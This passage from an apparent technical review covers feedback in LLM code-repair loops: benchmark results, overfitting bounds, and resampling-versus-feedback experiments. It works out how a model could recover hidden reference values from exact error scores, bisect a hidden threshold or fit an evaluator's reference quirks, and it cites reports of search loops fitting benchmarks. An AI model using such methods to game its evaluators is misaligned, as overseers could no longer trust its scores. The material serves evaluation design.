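The two-round Aider protocol has little to withhold from the model, and Mishra and colleagues report its results in a useful way. Besides the share of tasks solved in the first round and by the end of the second, they give the conditional recovery rate, the share of first-round failures that the model fixed in round two. Each configuration below had four trials on each of the 26 tasks, or 104 runs. All but Luna are versions of GLM-4.7-Flash.

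| Configuration | Solved in round one | Solved by round two | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, a separately hosted model | 24.0% | 64.4% | 42 of 79 (53.2%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before further training | 1.9% | 17.3% | 16 of 102 (15.7%) |
| SFT v5 | 23.1% | 39.4% | 17 of 80 (21.2%) |
| Synth v1 | 36.5% | 46.2% | 10 of 66 (15.2%) |
| Generalized C++ | 45.2% | 61.5% | 17 of 57 (29.8%) |

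Luna and Generalized C++ score within three points of each other after two rounds, but Luna solves far more of its tasks through repair, which the two-round score alone does not show. Synth v1 does better than SFT v5 on first attempts but recovers from failures less often, so training that improves first attempts does not necessarily improve repair.

The recovery rates still have to be compared carefully, because a model that solves more tasks in round one usually has harder ones left to repair. Giving every model the same failed programs would be fairer, but it would no longer test how a model repairs its own mistakes.

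The prompts also differ. Luna and the untrained GLM received the original task descriptions, while the other three received extra details about the required interface and build, which Mishra and colleagues derived from the tests. A model without those details might choose the wrong function name, fail to compile, and get the right name from the error message. That would count as a recovery for Luna, while the three models given the details would have avoided the failure. The Generalized C++ figures also come from four selected trials, and six of the 26 tasks had appeared in its training. The table is therefore more useful as an example of how to report results than as a ranking of the models.

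### Error against a hidden reference

Solver tasks can return a number that measures how far off a solution is. In *CodePDE*, the first stage repairs programs that crash or produce invalid values. Up to four rounds of error messages raised the average share of working programs from 41% to 84%. The second stage shows the model three to five working solvers, each with a line such as "nRMSE: 1.355e-02 | Time: 4.56s | Empirical convergence rate: 0.913".

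The first number is the relative error, averaged over the cases. The convergence rate measures how quickly the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. At a rate of 1, halving the grid spacing halves the error, and at a rate of 2 it cuts the error to a quarter. If a method should have a rate of 2 and the measured rate is 0.9, the program probably has a mistake, perhaps at the boundary. The rate helps distinguish error caused by a coarse grid from error caused by a faulty method, which a single error value cannot do. A convergence test doesn't need a reference solution, because it can compare the solver's own outputs on successive grids.

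Li and colleagues use the error itself as the score, so they have no pass threshold to hide. In the prompt, they give the model a rough target by warning that an error well above 10⁻² probably means a bug. They measure the feedback on 50 cases for each equation and the final score on 100 others, so a solver that memorised the first 50 answers would gain nothing on the final score.

Li and colleagues' refinement results are limited evidence about repair because every model started from the same programs, the five best solvers from the first stage. GPT-4o mini's geometric mean error over the five equations fell from 0.208 to 0.0042, but much of that improvement may have come from starting with better code.

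Separate cases also don't protect against a flaw that all the cases share. *PDE-SHARP* gives an example using the advection equation, which describes a shape moving at constant speed. The exact solution is the starting shape, shifted, but the reference data came from a finite-volume solver, which tracks the flow between small cells and introduces errors. Solvers that shifted the shape got stuck at a relative error of about 10⁻³. When the error would not go down, the language models revising the solvers switched to a finite-volume method, which matched the data better. The lowest reported error was 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the best competing system.

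The final test used 100 fresh cases, but the same kind of solver had produced their reference data, so the new method did better on them too. Without error feedback, the models kept the analytical approach. *PDE-SHARP* presents the switch to the new method as useful adaptation to the data. In a test of equation solving, the switch means that a model can use the error signal to learn the numerical quirks of the evaluator's reference data. It is uncertain how far that happened here, because the program receives the starting shape only at grid points, and shifting it between those points also adds some error.

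### A residual that needs no reference

The residual feedback in *PDE-SHARP* is computed from only the equation and the program's output, so it reveals nothing about the reference data. However, it is a less reliable guide to accuracy than feedback computed from that data.

The Helmholtz task from *PDEAgent-Bench*, −Δu − 225u = f, shows why. Let e be the difference between the program's output and the true solution, and suppose the boundary values are right. Subtracting the two equations leaves a residual of

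r = −Δe − 225e

If the error e has the shape sin(mπx) sin(nπy), then the residual is r = [(m² + n²)π² − 225] e. The factor in brackets is about −205 for m = n = 1 and about 22 for m = 3 and n = 4. Two errors of the same size can therefore produce residuals that differ in size by about a factor of nine, and a model that sees only the residual may spend its attempts on the less important error.

A useless answer can also have a residual of zero. For example, a program that returns 0 everywhere satisfies the advection equation exactly but ignores the starting shape. The feedback therefore also has to include the mismatch with the initial and boundary conditions. GPT-4o listed that mismatch when *PDE-SHARP* asked it to suggest signals for this equation.

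In *PDE-SHARP*, error feedback gave better results than residual feedback when the final score was error against the reference. This is expected because the feedback and the score use the same measure, and the advection case suggests that some of the advantage may come from fitting the reference. Some systems use both signals. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, a review by Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), describes one called AutoNumerics, which gets errors and residuals from program runs.

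### Speed-up on graphics processors

Kernel tasks often have no reference solution to hide. The model receives a slow but correct program and has to write a faster one that gives the same results. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the model passes the original program and its own kernel to a checking tool. The tool returns an error, or confirms that the kernel is correct and gives its speed-up.

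The prompt template in *GPU Forecasters* specifies the messages exactly. Each prompt contains the latest kernel and one of four reports:

- If the kernel doesn't compile, the model sees the first 2,000 characters of the compiler's error.
- If it crashes, the model sees the type of error, the first 1,000 characters of the message and the last 3,000 characters of the traceback.
- If it gives the wrong output, the model learns that the output differs from the reference, with up to 2,000 characters of detail.
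- If it is correct, the model sees the overall speed-up and a line for each test case, starting with the slowest.

The last report includes an instruction to concentrate on the slowest cases. Speed-up also reveals the baseline runtime, since a kernel that takes 5 milliseconds and is twice as fast as the reference implies a reference time of 10 milliseconds. *PDEAgent-Bench* hides its baseline runtime because the model could work out the threshold from it. Hiding it here would achieve little, since the model could time the reference code itself. Revealing the list of cases is riskier because a model can tune its kernel to those input sizes. That is fine if they are the only sizes the kernel must handle, but the results are misleading if they are meant to represent a wider range.

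Related work returns feedback in much the same order. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a training method with up to five refinement turns. The method returns compiler errors first, then failed test cases, and speed-up once the program is correct. *LEAP* (2026) evaluates models on KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks, over up to three turns and reports cumulative accuracy after each one.

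Cumulative accuracy only rises, but average speed can fall as more programs become correct. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), refinement raised the share of correct kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%, while their average speed-up dropped from 1.58 to 1.44. The newly repaired kernels were slower, averaging 1.16 after the first round and 1.32 after the second. If the original kernels stayed at 1.58, adding the repaired ones would lower the average to between 1.41 and 1.47, so the whole decline could have happened without any kernel getting slower. Reporting the share of tasks with a correct kernel above a fixed speed-up would avoid this, because a slow repair could not lower the score.

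## What repeated answers can reveal: the theory

Each time the model submits a program, it also queries the evaluator, whose reply depends on hidden tests, a hidden reference solution or a hidden threshold. The same situation arises in statistics when analysts query one data set repeatedly and choose each new question based on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this subject, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Its methods give an upper limit on how far a given kind of feedback could mislead an evaluator.

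### Counting the programs a model could submit

Take a deterministic model, which always writes the same program for the same prompt, and suppose the evaluator has M different messages for a failure. The model has one possible first program. It has at most M second programs, one for each message, and at most M² third programs, one for each pair of messages. Over T attempts it can submit at most

1 + M + M² + … + M^(T−1)

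different programs. Anyone with access to the model could list them all by feeding it every possible message, without seeing a single hidden test.

Now suppose the n hidden tests are independent random draws from all the inputs the program might meet. For one program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its pass rate on the hidden tests differs from its true pass rate by more than ε. That chance is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With N possible programs, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading pass rate is at most N times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

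ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this kind of counting to adaptive questions. If all the replies so far fit into k bits, the next analysis is at most 2^k times as likely to go wrong as it would be on fresh data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the margin in the form above.

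For 100 hidden tests, three attempts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the results are:

| Message after a failure | M | Possible programs | Margin | Highest true failure rate after passing all 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 1 | 3 | 0.155 | 4.0% |
| One of three stage labels | 3 | 13 | 0.177 | 5.4% |
| An error to three significant digits | 9,000 | 81,009,001 | 0.331 | 19.1% |

The 9,000 comes from 900 three-digit values in each of ten powers of ten. The last column suits coding tests better, since a program usually has to pass every test. A program that fails on a share p of all inputs passes 100 random tests with probability (1 − p)^100. The column gives the p at which N times that probability equals 0.05.

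A verdict can be "pass" or "fail", but a bare "failed" has M = 1 because the loop stops at a pass. Any model writing a second program must have received a failure, so the second prompt is the same whatever the hidden tests contain. The model could have written all three programs in advance. If the loop continued after a pass, M would be 2 and there would be seven possible programs.

Most models choose their words partly at random. The bound still applies because it holds for each fixed set of random choices, as long as those choices don't depend on the hidden tests.

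These margins are worst-case limits, not forecasts of what a model will do. The third row allows for a model that writes a different program for each of 9,000 error values, and for one of the 81 million possibilities to suit the tests by chance. A real model would probably write much the same program whether the error was 9.91 × 10⁻⁴ or 9.92 × 10⁻⁴.

The assumption of random tests is also optimistic, because people usually choose tests by hand. They also write few of them. With eight tests, about the HumanEval average, the margin is 0.55 even when the feedback is only "failed". A solver task has only one reference solution, and its values at neighbouring grid points depend on one another, so 10,000 points are not equivalent to 10,000 independent tests. The formula is more useful for comparing kinds of feedback. For example, an evaluator that returns three-digit errors would need about 460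 tests, instead of 100, to keep the margin at 0.155.

### Recovering the answer from exact scores

Counting treats every message alike, but an exact score can give away hidden values through ordinary algebra. Let g be the list of N hidden reference values and u the list a program returns. The square of *PDEAgent-Bench*'s relative error is

e² = ‖u − g‖² / ‖g‖²

Multiplying by ‖g‖² and expanding the numerator gives

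e²‖g‖² = ‖u‖² − 2⟨u, g⟩ + ‖g‖²

where ⟨u, g⟩ is the sum of the products u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … over all the points. Rearranging gives

2⟨u, g⟩ − (1 − e²)‖g‖² = ‖u‖²

The model has u and e. The equation is linear in its unknowns, which are the N hidden values and ‖g‖², so N + 1 suitable submissions are enough to determine every hidden value.

The earlier example with correct values 3 and 4 needs three submissions. Write s for ‖g‖²:

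| Submitted values | Reported e² | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 2g₁ − 0.20s = 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.68 | 4g₁ − 0.32s = 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.72 | 2g₂ − 0.28s = 1 |

Doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second leaves 0.08s = 2, so s = 25. The first equation then gives g₁ = 3 and the third gives g₂ = 4. Replacing (2, 0) with (1, 1) would waste an attempt, because its equation is the sum of the other two.

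A grid of 10,000 points would take 10,001 submissions. A loop with three attempts returns only two errors before the last program, so the model cannot recover the grid this way. But the number of submissions needed depends on the number of unknowns, which can be much smaller than the number of grid points. Suppose the model has worked out that the solution is a·p + b·q, where p and q are known patterns and only a and b are unknown. If the patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, a and b take the places of g₁ and g₂ in the example, and three errors are enough to recover them however fine the grid is.

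Even two errors are nearly enough, because the model also knows that s = a² + b². With a = 3 and b = 4, submitting p and then q leaves only two candidates, (3, 4) and roughly (0.57, 0.59). A crude numerical solution would show which is right, and the model could submit it on the third attempt.

Rounding the score makes each equation approximate, which slows this kind of attack but may not stop it. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) reports a related attack in a real Kaggle contest. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories, and the website returned the log loss, a score based on the probability a contestant gives to each correct label. Whitehill chose probabilities for six images at a time so that each of the 729 possible labellings would produce a noticeably different score, and the reported score then identified the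 correct labelling. Whitehill could not find probabilities for seven images that kept the scores far enough apart.

Whitehill recovered all 512 labels with fewer than 100 submissions. He reached fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier, then fell to 225th when the organisers ranked contestants on a larger set of images. The contest allowed five submissions a day for weeks, so a repair loop with three attempts allows far less probing. A system can probe more if it keeps notes from one run of a task to the next.

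### Closing in on a threshold

If a program fails the accuracy check with a reported error of 4 × 10⁻³, the threshold must be below 4 × 10⁻³. A second failure with an error of 10⁻³ lowers that upper bound to 10⁻³. A pass would give a lower bound, but if the loop stops at the first pass, the model has no further attempt where it could use that bound.

If the loop continues after a pass, the model can find the threshold by bisection. Suppose the threshold lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹. Submitting a solution with an error near 3 × 10⁻⁴, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, shows which half contains the threshold, and each further submission halves the range again. Ten submissions locate the threshold to within about 1%. A model that already has an accurate solution can produce the errors it needs by slightly perturbing that solution. This matters most when the score rewards speed, because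 the model can then use the coarsest solver that still passes.

A stage label can also help reveal a floor for the error threshold. When the evaluator checks accuracy before runtime, "too slow" implies that the error was small enough to pass. If the packet also included the error, the model would know, while the loop was still running, that the threshold was at least that large. *PDEAgent-Bench* leaves the error out of its runtime feedback, so the model gets no such floor. The leak is mild in either case, since a threshold contains no part of the solution.

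### Leaks without a message

An evaluator that sends no feedback still reveals information if it decides when the loop stops. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using questions with known answers. The models could revise an answer up to twice. In one condition the loop stopped as soon as the answer was correct, and in the other the models decided whether to keep an answer.

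| Model and question set | First answer correct | After revision, correct answer stops the loop | After revision, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In the first condition, a model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, because the loop stops once the answer is correct. Without that stopping rule, revision lowered every score. The common-sense questions have five options each, so keeping GPT-3.5's first answers and guessing at random among the untried options after each wrong one would have scored about 87.9%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore required no skill at correction.

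These models are old, and newer ones may judge their own answers better, but the stopping rule works the same way for any model. A coding benchmark that counts a task as solved when any attempt passes uses the hidden tests to pick the best of several programs. A user would have to pick one without those tests. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by letting only the public tests end the loop.

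*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep a change only if it passes a benchmark. Its method returns only the decision to keep or reject each change. Even these decisions carry information, so the method divides its allowance for error among all possible sequences of them.

Extra attempts also produce more false passes, in which a wrong program happens to satisfy the tests. If a model can't solve a task but each try has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one in five independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that keeps making the same mistake will accumulate false passes more slowly, while feedback that steers it toward the particular tests could make them more frequent.

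*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied false passes under blind resampling by running programs that had passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests on much larger test suites. The worse a model did on single attempts, the more often its passing programs turned out to be wrong.

More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If each attempt at a task has probability p of producing a correct program and probability f of producing a wrong one that passes (a false pass), the first program to pass is correct with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts the model gets. That is 92% at p = 0.60 and f = 0.05, but only 50% at p = f = 0.05. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard ones, where p is low. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts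 was often below ten, even with free computing.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

The two best-known remedies both limit what each reply can reveal. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents one for competition leaderboards. The organiser picks a step size and stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the organiser releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best score again.

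Suppose the step is 0.05 and four submissions have error rates of 0.40, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.35. The contestant sees 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. The contestant can't tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first, and so can't build on an improvement that may have been luck.

The proof again relies on counting possible submissions. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.05 only about twenty times, so most replies repeat the previous one, and few distinct sequences of replies are possible. After k submissions scored on n hidden examples, the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n).

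Blum and Hardt show that second rate with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined labels beat chance on the leaderboard but not on fresh examples. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly under this attack, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the Ladder changed the top ten only slightly.

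The Ladder's main drawback for code repair is that it withholds small improvements, which a model may need to see to know that its last change helped. It also needs a lot of data, since halving its error takes eight times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample needed to guarantee a given error also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls. Separate runs of a model on the same task are comparable to extra accounts if someone pools the logs from those runs.

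The protection weakens further when feedback covers several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards that users can re-rank by weighting the criteria differently. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best under some weighting, so many more submissions trigger a new release. The required test set size grows only as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it reaches √k when the number of criteria grows like log k.

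They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. When the attacker saw the overall score only if it set a new record, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. When it saw task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. Packets that list a speed-up for each test case, as in *GPU Forecasters*, are closer to task-by-task scores.

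The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues instead lets an analyst who has a training set ask questions about a separate hidden set, the holdout. For each question, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the answers from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could already calculate. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised limit, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

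In a coding test, the public tests could serve as the training set. With a limit of 0.04, a program that passed 90% of the public tests and 88% of the hidden ones would get back 90%. A program that passed 90% of the public tests but only 60% of the hidden ones would get back a number near 60%, and this would use one unit of budget. The noise provides differential privacy, which means replacing any single hidden test would barely change the probability of any reply.

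Dwork and colleagues tried this on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples whose labels were coin flips, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout both to select 500 variables and to test the finished classifier, the reported accuracy was above 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points.

The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For three questions, an error of at most 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require about 840,000 hidden tests, though Dwork and colleagues do not intend them for direct use. Simple counting gives a margin of 0.1 with about 313 tests for an evaluator that returns one of three stage labels over three attempts. Thresholdout is valuable when analysts ask thousands of questions, but in a short repair loop, restricting the evaluator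 to a small set of messages gives protection with fewer tests.

### Overfitting in real competitions

Kaggle normally shows contestants a public score from one part of the test set and decides the final ranking on another. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes this split as a guard against overfitting. Comparing the public and final rankings also shows how much overfitting occurred. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared them across more than a hundred contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

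*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a contest to detect Higgs boson events in which a team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Automated searches for good training settings sometimes fail in a similar way, choosing settings that look better on the reused data but do worse on fresh data than settings already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such loss in about 60% of the searches it reanalysed.

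Blum and Hardt suggest that the record is generally good because people who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another possible reason is that successful methods can be described briefly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses the length of that description to estimate overfitting, since a short description can hold little information about quirks of the test set.

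Bertran and colleagues tested the second idea with AI agents that trained models on eight data sets. They summarised an agent's method in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent's result was within 5% of the original's, or better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight data sets, they matched or slightly beat agents that saw full scores.

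This is encouraging for sparse feedback, but an agent tuning a model mostly has to choose among known techniques, while an agent repairing a program may have to find a particular faulty line. The low rate of overfitting also does not hold in every setting. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports language-model search loops that fitted their code to the benchmark without being told to cheat.

Competitions also have far more hidden data than most coding tasks. The Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt replayed had 3,600 public test examples, so learning one answer and hard-coding it would change the score by less than 0.03 percentage points. `busiest_hour` had twelve tests, and hard-coding one answer turned a failure into a pass.

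## Experiments that separate feedback from the extra attempt

The bounds on overfitting limit how far feedback can mislead an evaluator, but they don't show how much it helps the model. Most published gains from repair don't show this either, because a second attempt can succeed without feedback. To measure what feedback contributes, an experimenter has to give the same model the same number of extra attempts without it.

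### Early doubts about self-repair

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) is an early example of this comparison. A model wrote several programs for each task, then one or more repairs of each program that failed. For each repair, the model received the failed program and an error message, explained the fault, and rewrote the code. The baseline was a set of independently written programs equal in number to the initial programs and repairs combined.

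On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how the attempts were divided between initial programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 independent programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22. Olausson and colleagues think that a wide range of initial programs helps because one of them is more likely to be close to correct. They could not predict where repair would do better than independent attempts, since problems whose programs are easy to repair also tend to be easy to solve from scratch.

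They traced much of the weakness to diagnosis. When GPT-4 repaired its programs, 33.3% of the repairs passed using its own explanations, compared with 52.6% using explanations from human programmers. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans.

Arimbur's comparison suggests that newer models do better at repair, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the resampling at 0.8. Repair matched or beat resampling for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

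### Four kinds of retry

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, took the feedback packet apart. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B). The tasks were the 378 Python problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one first attempt per task, which all conditions shared. After a failure it had up to eight retries, with one of four prompts:

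- **Resampling:** the original prompt and nothing else.
- **Placebo:** the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- **Feedback:** the failed program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Reflection:** the same feedback, with an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting.

The difference between the placebo and resampling conditions measures the effect of showing a model its own failed program, and the difference between the feedback and placebo conditions measures the value of the test output.

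| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the 1.5B model, feedback raised the success rate by 12.2 points over a single attempt, while resampling raised it by 18.3 points. Without the resampling comparison, an ordinary repair study would have reported the feedback gain as a success. Of the 164 tasks the model failed at first, it later solved about 69 with resampling and 46 with feedback.

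Showing the failed program caused the harm. When it appeared with only a failure notice, scores fell by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B, both statistically significant. Adding the test output then raised scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, none distinguishable from zero, and the conditions tied at 7B.

The design favored feedback, because the values in the packet came from the same tests that decided the score, and a model could have gained by hard-coding them. Feedback still did worse than resampling at the two smaller sizes. At 1.5B, the model wrote about 63,000 tokens with resampling, 129,000 with feedback and 345,000 with reflection, partly because a loop that succeeds sooner also stops sooner.

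### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma's explanation is anchoring. To measure it, Verma scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the previous one, from 0 to 1. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it (above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% under resampling.

High similarity is not itself a fault, since adding 40 correct characters to a 400-character program would count as near-identical but might be exactly the right repair. The pass rates are the evidence of harm, and the similarity scores suggest how it happens. The results for reflection are consistent with this explanation, since it lowered similarity somewhat and did at least as well as the other two conditions that showed the failed program. But reflection never significantly beat resampling, and at 7B it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

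*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that call software tools. It measures how strongly a record of a failed call makes a model favour the same call again. Replacing that call in the record with a different failed call removed most of the effect, so the wording of the particular failure mattered much more than the presence of a failure.

Longer prompts might also confuse small models, regardless of content. Verma checked this by adding two solved programs for other tasks and found no significant change. The check is indirect because it used first attempts on all 378 tasks instead of retries after a failure.

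Verma then repeated the main experiment with an unquantised copy of the 1.5B model, whose weights were not compressed, and with two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. The penalty for showing the failed program appeared each time. Across the six configurations, it was smaller where first attempts were better, with a correlation of 0.96. The last column below gives the penalty as a share of the tasks each model failed on its first attempt.

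| Model | First attempt | Points lost by showing the failed program | Share of first-attempt failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, unquantised | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

Verma attributes the trend to models committing to a bad first attempt, which does less harm as first attempts get better. But the trend is also partly arithmetic, because a model that solves 71% of the tasks on its first attempt has only 29% left on which a bad packet can lower its score. As a share of first-attempt failures, the penalty is about the same for a model that first solves 20% of the tasks as for one that solves 60%. It is clearly lower only for the two largest models, so the evidence for a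 link with ability comes mostly from those two.

### When eight samples have already failed

Many of Verma's tasks were easy to solve on another try, which favours resampling. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) looked at harder cases. İşcan paired three models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters with tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and kept only the 512 pairs where eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests. İşcan then took at most 60 cases for each combination of model and benchmark and dropped one whose prompt might have been too long, leaving 290 cases that covered 202 different tasks.

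Each condition allowed four attempts per case. Prompts that included a failed program used the one that had passed the most public tests so far and added an instruction to write a corrected, different solution. A case counted as solved only if the same program passed both the public tests and a separate hidden set.

| Added to the original prompt | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
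| Failed program and up to six public tests it failed | 26 |
| Only the instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Up to six failed public tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

The placebo had the same layout and number of bullet points as the real feedback, but each bullet was a generic requirement. The model solved 22 cases only with the real test results and 7 only with the placebo. Information about the error therefore helped a model that was shown its failed program, but only enough to bring it back to the level of blind resampling.

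Feedback and resampling each solved only 9% of the cases, and İşcan's 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.4 points in favour of resampling to 4.4 points in favour of feedback. The equal totals therefore don't rule out a sizeable difference between the two. If anything, the selection of cases put resampling at a disadvantage, because repeated sampling had already failed on all of them.

Feedback and resampling solved largely different cases, with 20 solved only by feedback and 20 only by resampling. Much of this difference could be luck, because resampling with and without the one-line instruction also gave different results on 33 cases, although the prompts were almost the same. The counts therefore don't establish that feedback and resampling suit different tasks or that a mixture would do better.

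Anchoring explains only part of the results in the table. When the prompt included the failed tests but no program, the model had nothing to copy, yet it solved 11 fewer cases than with the original prompt alone. This comparison was not among İşcan's planned tests and the evidence is modest, but it suggests that extra text can make very small models perform worse even when the text is accurate and relevant.

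The hidden tests gave a more reassuring result about leakage. Resampling produced a program that passed the public tests in 42 cases, and in 26 of those at least one such program also passed the hidden tests. With feedback the numbers were 35 and 26, which is a larger share. The share should have been smaller with feedback if the models had mainly fitted their programs to the test results they saw.

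### Why the two authors disagree about error messages

Verma and İşcan both found that showing a small model its failed program, with no information about the error, works worse than simply asking again (blind resampling). Neither found any form of feedback that reliably beats blind resampling. Verma could not detect an effect from adding the test output, but İşcan found a clear one.

Some of this discrepancy comes from how the two studies count. Verma's 2.6-point difference at 3B is a share of all 378 tasks, and it is about 6.5 points as a share of the tasks the model had failed. İşcan's comparable difference, 26 cases against 8, is 6.2 points. Verma's estimate at 3B is therefore as large as İşcan's, but too uncertain to rule out chance. At 1.5B, Verma's difference is zero by either count.

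The packets and tasks also differed. İşcan showed up to six failed tests and the best program so far, while Verma's model saw its previous attempt, which might be worse than an earlier one. On İşcan's harder cases, a model that misread the task may need the expected outputs to learn what the program should do, whereas on easier tasks another draft often succeeds without them. Neither author varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

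İşcan's results hint that the quality of the failed program matters. Feedback solved 8 fewer cases than resampling among the 159 where the best earlier program had passed no public test, but 10 more among the 109 where it had passed at least a third. That would fit Verma's account, since a nearly correct program is a better starting point for edits. But İşcan found the pattern after the fact, and a new run on 69 such cases gave weaker results. Feedback solved 6 more than resampling, which could be chance, and only 1 more than the placebo.

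A month later, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a more elaborate packet on 40 hard tasks. A learned controller tracked the kinds of error a 1.5B model made and used them to build each retry prompt. The model solved 10 tasks with these prompts, 12 with a placebo that left out the facts about the error, and 8 with facts taken from another task.

İşcan also tried to put the error information into the model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 1,964 examples of failed programs and their errors. The model solved 8 tasks with the adapter, 8 without it, and 10 with a control adapter trained on examples whose errors had been shuffled among the tasks. These comparisons used only public tests, and each depended on at most eight tasks where the conditions had different outcomes. The results don't support learned error feedback, but the comparisons are far too small to overturn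 the June result.

### Robots and repositories

These experiments all used short Python functions. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) found a case where added text clearly beat resampling. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack cubes. For each of 252 failed programs, the model had up to five retries, and the simulator reset the scene before each retry.

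A rule-based checker assigned every failure one of 14 labels, such as "object grasped but not lifted", and each label came with fixed advice. Most conditions left the failed program out of the prompt.

| Retry prompt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Original prompt (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Advice for the observed failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
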